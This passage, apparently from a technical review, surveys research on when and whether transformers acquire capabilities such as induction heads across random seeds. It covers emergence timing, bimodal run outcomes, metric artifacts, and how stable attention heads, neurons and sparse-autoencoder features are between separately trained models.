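Unlike the usual escape-time formula for hidden units, the emergence law contains no logarithm. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, show how the two forms can fit together. In their simplest model, the input is a sequence of T random tokens of dimension d, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model must learn both the function and where to attend. Let w be its progress on the function and s the lead of the correct token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and while they are small,

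dw/dt = k(1 + s), ds/dt = kw, where k = 1/(√d · T).

The solution is w = sinh(kt) and s = cosh(kt) − 1. At first w grows in proportion to time and s in proportion to its square, so the model begins to learn the function before it learns where to look. Each then speeds up the other, and both grow exponentially at rate k. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

½ · √d · T · ln(ε · √d · T).

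With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling the sequence length from 512 to 1,024 multiplies this time by 2.17. The growth rate accounts for a factor of 2 and the logarithm for only 1.08. In simulations, a pure power law with exponents of 0.99 for T and 0.49 for d fitted almost perfectly. The time in language models could therefore also include a logarithmic factor that doesn't show up in a regression like that of Aoyama and colleagues.

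Unlike the log D waits of attention heads that must move apart, this time does not depend on a random starting difference, because the task pushes the weights in a useful direction from the first step. This may be one reason the emergence point varies so little between seeds. Another is that the measured score comes from the best head in the model, and the start of the earliest head should vary less than that of any particular head.

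### Why the change is abrupt

Singh and colleagues looked for the parts of the circuit that cause the delay. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of two labelled images followed by a repeat of one image, whose label the model had to give. During training, they fixed some of the model's internal computations at their ideal values and let the rest learn. This isolated three parts: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching the current token to that copy, and copying the label to the output.

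With two of these parts supplied, the third learned fairly smoothly. A plateau and a sudden drop appeared only when several parts had to develop together. The reason is similar to that for units with cubic utility, where each factor in a product learns slowly while the others are small. The parts also explain how data affect the timing, since more image classes delayed the matching part and more labels delayed the copying part. Each part learns much faster alone than in the full circuit, so researchers could estimate the effect of a change in the data without waiting for a complete run.

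*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory that includes what a model learns before it acquires an induction head. The target combines a rule based only on the last few tokens with a rule that requires an induction head. The model partly learns the simple rule, stays on a plateau, then acquires the induction head and converges. The length of the plateau depends on how the loss varies with the different weights and on the relative contributions of the two rules to the target.

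### Why longer contexts can speed up or delay emergence

For a minimal two-layer model, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the timing exactly up to constant factors. The input is a list of n pairs, each with an item and a label, and the model must give the label of a queried item. Starting from zero weights, training changes only 19 combinations of weights, of which three make up the induction head. They emerge in a fixed order:

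- **Output.** Even untrained attention returns the average of the context, which includes the correct label. The output weights learn to use it in a time proportional to n.
- **Matching.** The untrained first layer already passes on a weak trace of each preceding item, and the second layer learns to match it in a time proportional to n².
- **Previous-token attention.** This part comes last, once the other two provide a strong gradient.

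Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole wait about four times as long. The proof assumes that only these three combinations can change and that all inputs are at right angles to one another. In a similar task with ordinary transformers, Zucchet and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.25 instead of 2, so doubling the number of pairs made the wait 4.8 times as long.

In the emergence law, by contrast, longer contexts reduce the number of updates before emergence. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in language modelling, a longer context adds more tokens to each update and more repeated pairs to each sequence, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right token. These benefits should shrink as contexts grow. With a batch size of 128, there were signs of later emergence at the longest contexts they tried, up to 4,096 tokens. They do not know whether this is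 systematic, but it is a reason not to extend the law to the much longer contexts of current models.

Repetition has a clearer effect in the simpler tasks. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau shortens in proportion to the number of times the relevant token appears in a sequence. In the task that requires an induction head, repetition within a sequence made emergence up to four times faster, and showing some tokens more often across the dataset made it up to twice as fast. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts that failed on new data, such as choosing the most frequent value.

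### The law does not identify the head

The emergence law predicts when some head becomes an induction head but not which one, because the prefix-matching curve follows the best head at each checkpoint. Singh and colleagues studied which head specializes in a model with eight heads in its second layer. They trained the model eight more times from the same initial weights, each time with only one of these heads active. Every head learned the task alone, but at different speeds. The fastest was also the first to emerge and the strongest when all eight trained together.

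This suggests that the initial weights largely determine which head emerges first. The solo runs poorly predicted the order of the later heads. The second head to emerge in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone, perhaps because an existing induction head changes what the others can usefully learn. At the end of training, removing the strongest head reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others together could replace it.

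### Early-warning measures

A forecast made during a training run can use information about individual attention heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters, using the participation ratio, which describes how many directions a head's output varies in across 2,000 test sequences. If the output varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10.

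In Pythia 1B, the ratio for one head that later became an induction head rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, when the head still paid almost no attention to the correct token. By 6.3 billion tokens, it paid that token 172 times as much attention as an even spread would give. For all ten heads that Xu sampled from the final induction circuits, the ratio rose at least one checkpoint before attention to the correct token passed 50 times the even-spread level.

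The apparent twelvefold lead in Pythia is partly due to widely spaced checkpoints. In a separate measurement from the same study, at least one head had already passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens, so the real lead may have been much shorter. The ratio also rises in heads that will mostly attend to the first token of a sequence, so a rise indicates that a head is specializing but not which role it will take. Because Xu chose the ten heads from the finished models, the result does not show how often a rise would be a false alarm.

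Even a correctly predicted induction head may not remain one. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final induction circuit were in both. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training.

Other early-warning measures come from research on grokking, in which a small model fits its training data long before it generalizes to new examples. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the size of the weights usually changes only during or after the transition to generalization, and that measures based on the singular values of the weights give little advance notice. The curvature of the loss around the training path looks more promising. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that in experiments on modular arithmetic, this curvature began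 to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the model generalized. Artificially increasing the curvature did not make the model generalize sooner, so rising curvature may be a useful signal but not a sufficient cause.

A warning signal can also reveal a change without showing whether it is good. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) switched an image model to very small batches partway through training. After 25 batches, a measure computed from the model's hidden states clearly distinguished it from a model that continued normally, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. This early difference preceded an improvement in how well the model grouped images by class. The experiment used one seed per condition and thresholds chosen afterwards, so it cannot establish how much warning the measure would give in a new run.

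## Can the seed decide whether a capability is learned at all?

The seed has only a modest effect on when induction heads form, but it can determine whether a model learns some other capabilities at all. When two runs use the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds, one can learn the capability while the other fails.

### Two clusters of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add or count, using 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on producing sequences of 60. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

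At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy on the longer sequences and one with high accuracy. All the models had converged on the training lengths, so the low-accuracy runs had learned to add or count, but in a way that did not extend to longer sequences.

The smallest models all failed to learn addition. Zhao and colleagues first saw successful runs at three layers when they varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Above that minimum, increasing the model's size mainly raises the chance that a run succeeds, so a model may need to be well above the minimum before most runs succeed.

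### Why single runs jump while the average climbs

To see how this affects a graph of accuracy against model size, suppose every failing run scores 2%, every successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Mean accuracy | 2% | 11% | 24% | 37% | 55% | 72% | 86% |
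| Most common accuracy (mode) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One run per size, first example | 2% | 2% | 2% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One run per size, second example | 2% | 2% | 90% | 2% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 0 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 35 | 19 |

The mean rises gradually because it follows the chance of success. The mode jumps from 2% to 90% once successful runs outnumber failing ones. A researcher who trains one model per size gets one draw from each column. With these chances, about half of the resulting curves contain a single clean jump, which can come at any size from 2 to 7. Nearly all the others drop back at least once.

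Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in the addition task. The mode rose sharply at a certain size. The mean, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs mostly changed gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible.

They also drew curves that used the same seed number at every size. In the counting task, seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the most even rise. A seed's initial weights at one size have no meaningful relation to its initial weights at another, so neither number is special and each curve is in effect a series of independent draws. A curve is smooth when all its draws come from one cluster whose average gradually improves.

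Mean accuracy can also be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, mean accuracy fell over part of the range before it recovered. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but fewer runs succeeded.

### Relearning multiple-choice questions

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and of the output head, which converts the model's final hidden state into token probabilities. They then trained all the weights on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They repeated this process 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

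| Share of multiple-choice data | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 20% | all around 25% or above |

Random guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not produce valid answers. The two clusters at the 10% mixture therefore differ mainly in whether the model follows the multiple-choice format. Some runs in the upper cluster had also recovered part of the knowledge the questions test. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least about 25% in every run, and its runs split into clusters only when the mixture contained less multiple-choice data.

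Only the top of the network started from random weights, and the layers below kept what they had learned in pretraining. So the experiment measures the chance of relearning a format from limited data, which could differ a lot from the chance of learning it during pretraining.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five Pythia models from scratch with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs that had sudden spikes in the loss. However, the runs often gave different answers to the same question. By the end of training, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

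Averages over many questions can hide large differences in particular skills. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same models on single prompts, such as one that requires repeating a string from earlier in the text. Some smaller models never solved this prompt, depending on the seed, while all ten runs did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also solved it earlier on average. But solving one prompt does not establish a general skill, since only seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters solved every copying prompt in a further test.

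### Could the metric create the clusters?

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the apparent suddenness usually comes from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability

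accuracy ≈ p^L.

Suppose p, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 50% to 70% to 90% on a five-digit answer. The average number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, with most of the gain in the second step.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 models. Accuracy on long answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Small test sets also make improvement look more sudden, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions. With more test questions, even the smaller GPT-3 models scored above chance.

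Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with continuous scores. For addition, they took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over the test set. The runs still formed clusters, though less distinct ones for counting. For the Qwen model trained with 10% multiple-choice data, they used the negative log-likelihood, which rises smoothly as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that these scores had a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

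Defenders of the metric view still have a good reply, because a continuous score can be steep. If per-digit accuracy varies across seeds without a gap, runs at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% have about a 1%, 13%, 67% and 96% chance of getting 40 digits right. Small differences near the top of the accuracy scale become large differences in the score, and many runs can pile up at either end. The highest loss on any token can exaggerate differences in a similar way, since one unreliable digit determines it. Two clusters in a continuous score therefore don't prove that the runs differ in kind. To make this reply convincing for the Qwen runs, defenders would need to find a quantity that varies smoothly across seeds and predicts which cluster a run joins.

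The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues expect smooth progress beneath the jumps, and in the addition task mean accuracy did rise fairly smoothly above the minimum size. Training too few seeds, like using too few test questions, can make a gradual change look sudden. But a developer can't predict from a smooth average whether the next run will succeed.

Other evidence suggests that metrics explain only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU performance starts to improve once pretraining loss falls below a certain level, whether the score is accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the numerical test for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues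 used. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100, despite the obvious jump from 20% to 90%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs.

### What differs inside failing and successful runs?

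Zhao and colleagues clustered the runs by behaviour and did not examine individual heads or neurons, so their results do not establish that units in the failing runs did not specialize. The units may have specialized for a different solution, or they may have needed more time.

The earlier formula for escape times shows that delay alone could split runs into apparent successes and failures. In the example with 10,000 inputs and a growth rate of 0.5, 7% of runs have left the plateau by time 8, 50% by time 10, 80% by time 12 and 96% by time 15. If training stops at time 10, half the runs look like failures, though all would eventually succeed.

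Baherwani and colleagues provide causal evidence that attention patterns can hold back a capability. They took the last checkpoint before a model solved a prompt and the first one after. For each head, they made the earlier model use the later model's attention pattern on that prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation but was attending to the wrong tokens. For copying, the important heads included a previous-token head and one that attended to the token to be copied.

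Baherwani and colleagues trained models on a synthetic task in which each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits. An ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they supplied the right attention pattern during training by raising the attention scores of the relevant bits, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps. This fits the idea that some failing runs are still on a plateau when training ends. But they compared checkpoints within successful runs and did not examine the internals of the Pythia runs that never solved a prompt.

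In some other cases, a better explanation is that different seeds lead models to different solutions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The seed affected only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. Some models relied on shared words, so they might accept "the driver thanked the nurse" as following from "the nurse thanked the driver", while others took account of sentence structure.

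Juneja and colleagues then gradually blended the weights of pairs of models. The loss stayed low between models with the same strategy but tended to rise between models with different strategies. Reordering the units can also cause such a rise, but it could not explain why the models gave different answers. On a related task, detecting paraphrases, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes switched to the better strategy with more training. Models deep inside a cluster became more firmly part of it, so longer training would probably not have moved those with the worse strategy to the better one.

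Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, saw a similar split when they trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For "the dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "will", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". Both rules gave the right answer on all the question examples in training. Across 50 seeds per data mixture, every run that stabilized followed one of the two rules consistently, and the rest kept oscillating between them. Zhao and colleagues later found that three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on this task, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%. Here, greater capacity allowed models to commit to one rule, though some committed to the wrong one.

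The most direct comparison of units comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to check strings of brackets. The models could succeed in training either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The string "())(" separates the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong. The models varied in depth, number of heads and weight decay, with 15 combinations of initial weights and data order for each setting.

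Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention tracked the positions of nesting errors. Models in which a head did this on ordinary data were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the ambiguous strings, even among models of the same depth. One-layer models never had these heads and never learned the rule.

The researchers then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy on ordinary data fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the nesting rule depended on the type of tracking head. Models with one type followed the rule less closely, while models with another, more common type followed it more closely. The more common heads seemed to interfere with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. So even if successful runs have a head that failing runs lack, its absence may not be why they fail.

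Failed runs may not share a cause. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that only five of nine seeds produced a usable version of one language model. In one failed run, activity in the early layers varied in as few as one to five directions, while in another, activity in the middle layers spread over more than 130.

### Does variation between seeds peak near a transition?

In physics, fluctuations grow near a phase transition, so disagreement between seeds might reveal that one is close. For runs that fall into two tight clusters, the standard deviation is

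gap between the clusters × √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the chance of success. It is largest when q is one half, as in the made-up table. This would happen with any gradual change from failure to success, so a peak alone does not establish a phase transition. The shape of the distribution can add information. Two separate clusters resemble a first-order transition, where two states coexist, while a single broad cluster is closer to what a continuous transition produces.

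Several experiments do show the most disagreement between seeds at intermediate settings. In the Qwen runs, outcomes differed between seeds with 10% multiple-choice data but not with 20%. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different sentence structures in part of the training data. With fewer than five, models memorized the structures, and with at least 50, they reliably learned the correct rule. Between about 5 and 20, their behaviour was unstable and varied between seeds. The BERT-Small scores for syntactic heads varied similarly near their threshold.

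Evidence on timing is weaker. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long small networks take to grok, with five seeds for each of ten configurations. The standard deviation across seeds was typically 8% of the mean. The highest value, 18%, came from a configuration close to the boundary beyond which networks did not grok within the training budget, but one configuration with five seeds is weak evidence that timing varies more near that boundary.

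Disagreement between seeds can also peak partway through training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of five Pythia runs at each size. The runs became more alike up to about step 256, when they had mostly learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, although the loss kept falling in all of them. The larger models slowly became more alike again around when in-context learning improved, but the smallest hardly did. This timing fits a peak in disagreement near the formation of induction heads. However, induction heads may not explain the divergence, because it began as the models started to use context at all, and the learning rate was still rising for much of this period.

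A stronger test is whether the change gets sharper as the system grows. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) plots the share of successful runs against the number of examples per input dimension. For networks with five hidden units, the share rises steeply around 3.5. If this is a true phase transition, the curve should approach a step as the number of input dimensions increases. This test does not apply directly to a graph of success against model size, because size is already on the horizontal axis. Researchers could instead vary the share of multiple-choice data at several model sizes and check whether the range in which seeds disagree narrows as models grow.

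## Do separately trained models end up with the same specialists?

Two training runs can produce the same capability but divide the work differently among their units. The same role can also end up in a different unit in each run, so researchers have to match the units before comparing them.

### Two ways to match units

Both common methods start with a similarity score for every pair of units, one from each run. One-to-one matching uses no unit twice and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds this pairing without trying all n! possibilities. Best matching pairs each unit in the first run with the most similar unit in the second, even if another unit has the same partner.

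Suppose two runs have three heads each, with these similarities:

| | Run 2, head X | Run 2, head Y | Run 2, head Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, head A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Run 1, head B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Run 1, head C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Best matching pairs both A and B with X, and C with Z, for an average of 0.87. One-to-one matching pairs A with X, B with Y and C with Z, for an average of 0.73. Best matching hides that run 1 has two heads of a kind that appears only once in run 2, and that Y has no close counterpart. One-to-one matching reveals both facts but can exaggerate how much the runs differ. If B is just a spare copy of A, the two runs share that role, yet B scores only 0.4. Neither method detects when a role performed by one unit in one run is split between two in the other.

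### How stable are attention heads?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied best matching to 26 configurations of small language models. Twenty-four of them varied in the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), and whether they had hidden neurons and used weight decay. The researchers trained each of these 50 times from different seeds. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with five runs each.

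A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table of the weights that each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. Bali and colleagues treated each table as one long vector and compared heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. To calculate a head's stability, they averaged its similarity to each other head over 100 prompts, took the best match in the same layer of each other run, and averaged those best matches over the runs.

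In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Allowing matches between heads in different layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

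To see whether unstable heads matter, the researchers disabled each head in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, so unstable heads were relatively more important in deeper layers. This is weak evidence, because Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and with eight heads per layer, correlations between unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.38.

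Weight decay had a clearer effect. It raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without hidden neurons, with little change in how well they predicted text. Stability rose little in shallow models with hidden neurons. The smaller models provide the best evidence, because the two versions of GPT-2 small differed in learning rate as well as weight decay (0.00005 without weight decay and 0.0001 with it).

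The researchers tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The two-layer configurations add little evidence, because a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1.

### What the stability score can miss

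A head can score highly without having its own counterpart in another run, because a head in a layer of near copies will match well in almost any run. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within each layer and found that they were similar in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle ones. The dip in scores in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect greater specialization there, rather than roles that vary more between seeds. Weight decay can also make units more alike, so the gain from it is ambiguous too.

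The score for unrelated heads is also well above zero on short prompts, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree on the first two tokens of any prompt. With n tokens, their similarity is therefore 2/n, or 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the fall could come from this effect of prompt length on the score.

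Finally, heads with similar attention can produce different outputs, because the output also depends on what a head copies from each token. This matters most when heads attend mainly to the marker at the start of a text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that in one GPT-2 medium model, the median head's output from this marker was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens, so a head that attends mainly to the marker produces little output.

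Suppose two heads each give this marker 90% of their attention and give the other 10% to a single word, which is different for each head. The cosine similarity of their attention is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. But if the marker contributes 19.4 times less than a word per unit of attention, it adds 0.9/19.4 = 0.046 to each head's output, compared with 0.1 from the word. Most of each head's output then comes from a word the other head doesn't attend to.

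### Five senses in which circuits can be the same

Trott argues that researchers need to specify what they expect to carry over from one model to another, and proposes five kinds of correspondence. The last column of the table shows what Trott found about each in a study of previous-token heads.

| Correspondence | Two circuits match if their parts | Finding for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
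| Functional | do the same job | attention only, effect on predictions not tested |
| Developmental | appear at similar points in training | very regular |
| Positional | occupy similar layers, in absolute or relative terms | limited |
| Relational | interact with other parts in the same way | not tested |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | not tested |

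Trott treats function as the minimum requirement and the other four criteria as extra information. Two circuits that do the same job but form at different times are still worth telling apart, especially if a known difference between the models explains the timing. Induction heads are a promising case because they meet four of the five criteria. They have a common function, follow similar trajectories in training, depend on previous-token heads and tend to form at similar relative depths.

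The study covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott ran the models on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, measured the share of attention that each head gave to the previous token, and tracked the highest share in each model. This share rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all sizes and seeds explained 95% of the variance. The trajectories of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger models, the share rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

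These figures partly reflect the shape of the curves, because any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly. The wide spacing of Pythia's early checkpoints also hides smaller differences in timing. As with induction heads, the highest value does not show which head produced it.

Position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. The result for position also depends on how a previous-token head is defined. When Trott used another definition, which compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, the timing results were essentially the same but the position results differed.

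Separately trained models can develop similar specialists in different layers and still perform comparably. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that one seed reached comparable accuracy on long-distance bracket matching with specialized attention in the first layer instead of the second. A method that matches heads only within the same layer would miss this correspondence.

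### Few neurons have a close counterpart

For hidden neurons, Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter test with a baseline for chance. They took five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds and recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of them. The average difference between the two results is the neuron's excess correlation:

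excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures).

If single neurons had no special status, the mixtures would match just as well and the excess would be about zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%).

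The share of neurons that count as universal depends strongly on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small runs and found that late in training, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

Many universal neurons have a clear role, such as responding to a particular word, the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly. Many have near duplicates in the same model, and best matching can count all of these as universal even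 if another run has only one such neuron.

Nandan and colleagues report that disabling the universal neurons changed a model's predictions far more than disabling all the others. Taken literally, this means that disabling about 94% of the neurons had minimal effect, which is hard to believe. To show that universal neurons are unusually important, the effect of disabling them needs to be compared with the effect of disabling an equally large random group.

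Runs may have a similar mix of roles even when few of their neurons match. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years, became more common after the middle layers. Close to the output, neurons that lower the probability of such groups became much more common instead. The seed had little effect on this pattern.

### When the tool has its own seed

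Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead study features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a feature. The autoencoder's own units are also interchangeable and start with random weights, so its specialists can depend on its seed even when the language model stays the same.

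In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then matched the features one-to-one. Each feature has one weight vector that detects it and another that writes it back, and they counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features, and larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

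Agreement was lower for longer lists of features and higher after longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports lower agreement for longer lists, with 91.8% of features matching across seeds in a list of 512, 87.0% in a list of 4,096 and 54.5% in a list of 32,768. However, the longest list allowed twice as many features to be active at once, which Paulo and Belrose found also reduces agreement.

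The features that recur seem to be the more important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Best matching and one-to-one matching identified almost the same shared features.

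Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in nearly the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. The autoencoders may therefore describe the same region with different sets of directions. In a test on artificial data with known features, 80 features pointed in generic directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared almost perfectly across seeds, while the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The test shows that features can be unstable for this reason, but not that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

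Some differences are larger than this. Paulo and Belrose found features in one autoencoder that had convincing explanations but no close match in the other, so a single autoencoder can miss interpretable features. But a convincing explanation alone doesn't show that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, automatic explanations could still score highly, but few features recurred across seeds.

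Comparing the directions of two features does not show whether they do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses this by removing one feature at a time and comparing the effects across seeds.

Methods for finding circuits can also give different results when repeated on the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three independent runs of an automatic search for the important connections in each of several Pythia models, under five input conditions. Between 87% and 89% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one run, while 60% to 82% of those common to all five conditions appeared in all three. If researchers search each of two models once and find different connections, much of the difference may come from the search.

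### The same information in different coordinates

To isolate differences between models, researchers can apply one fixed tool to several of them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) does this with nine Pythia-70M models trained with different random seeds. When an autoencoder trained on one model's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) was applied to another model, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. After this rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well as one trained on the second model.

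Such a rotation is much like a relabelling, because the model computes the same function if the vectors in the residual stream and the weights that read and write them all rotate together, apart from complications with normalization. The result suggests that the runs represent much the same information in different coordinates.

McCann also reports a result that is harder to explain. Without any rotation, the autoencoders' features already matched across models with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. A random rotation should have destroyed this agreement, because in 512 dimensions a random direction's best match among several thousand others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. The features may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same weights and many features barely moved. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a widely used collection of autoencoders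 that all started from the same seed.

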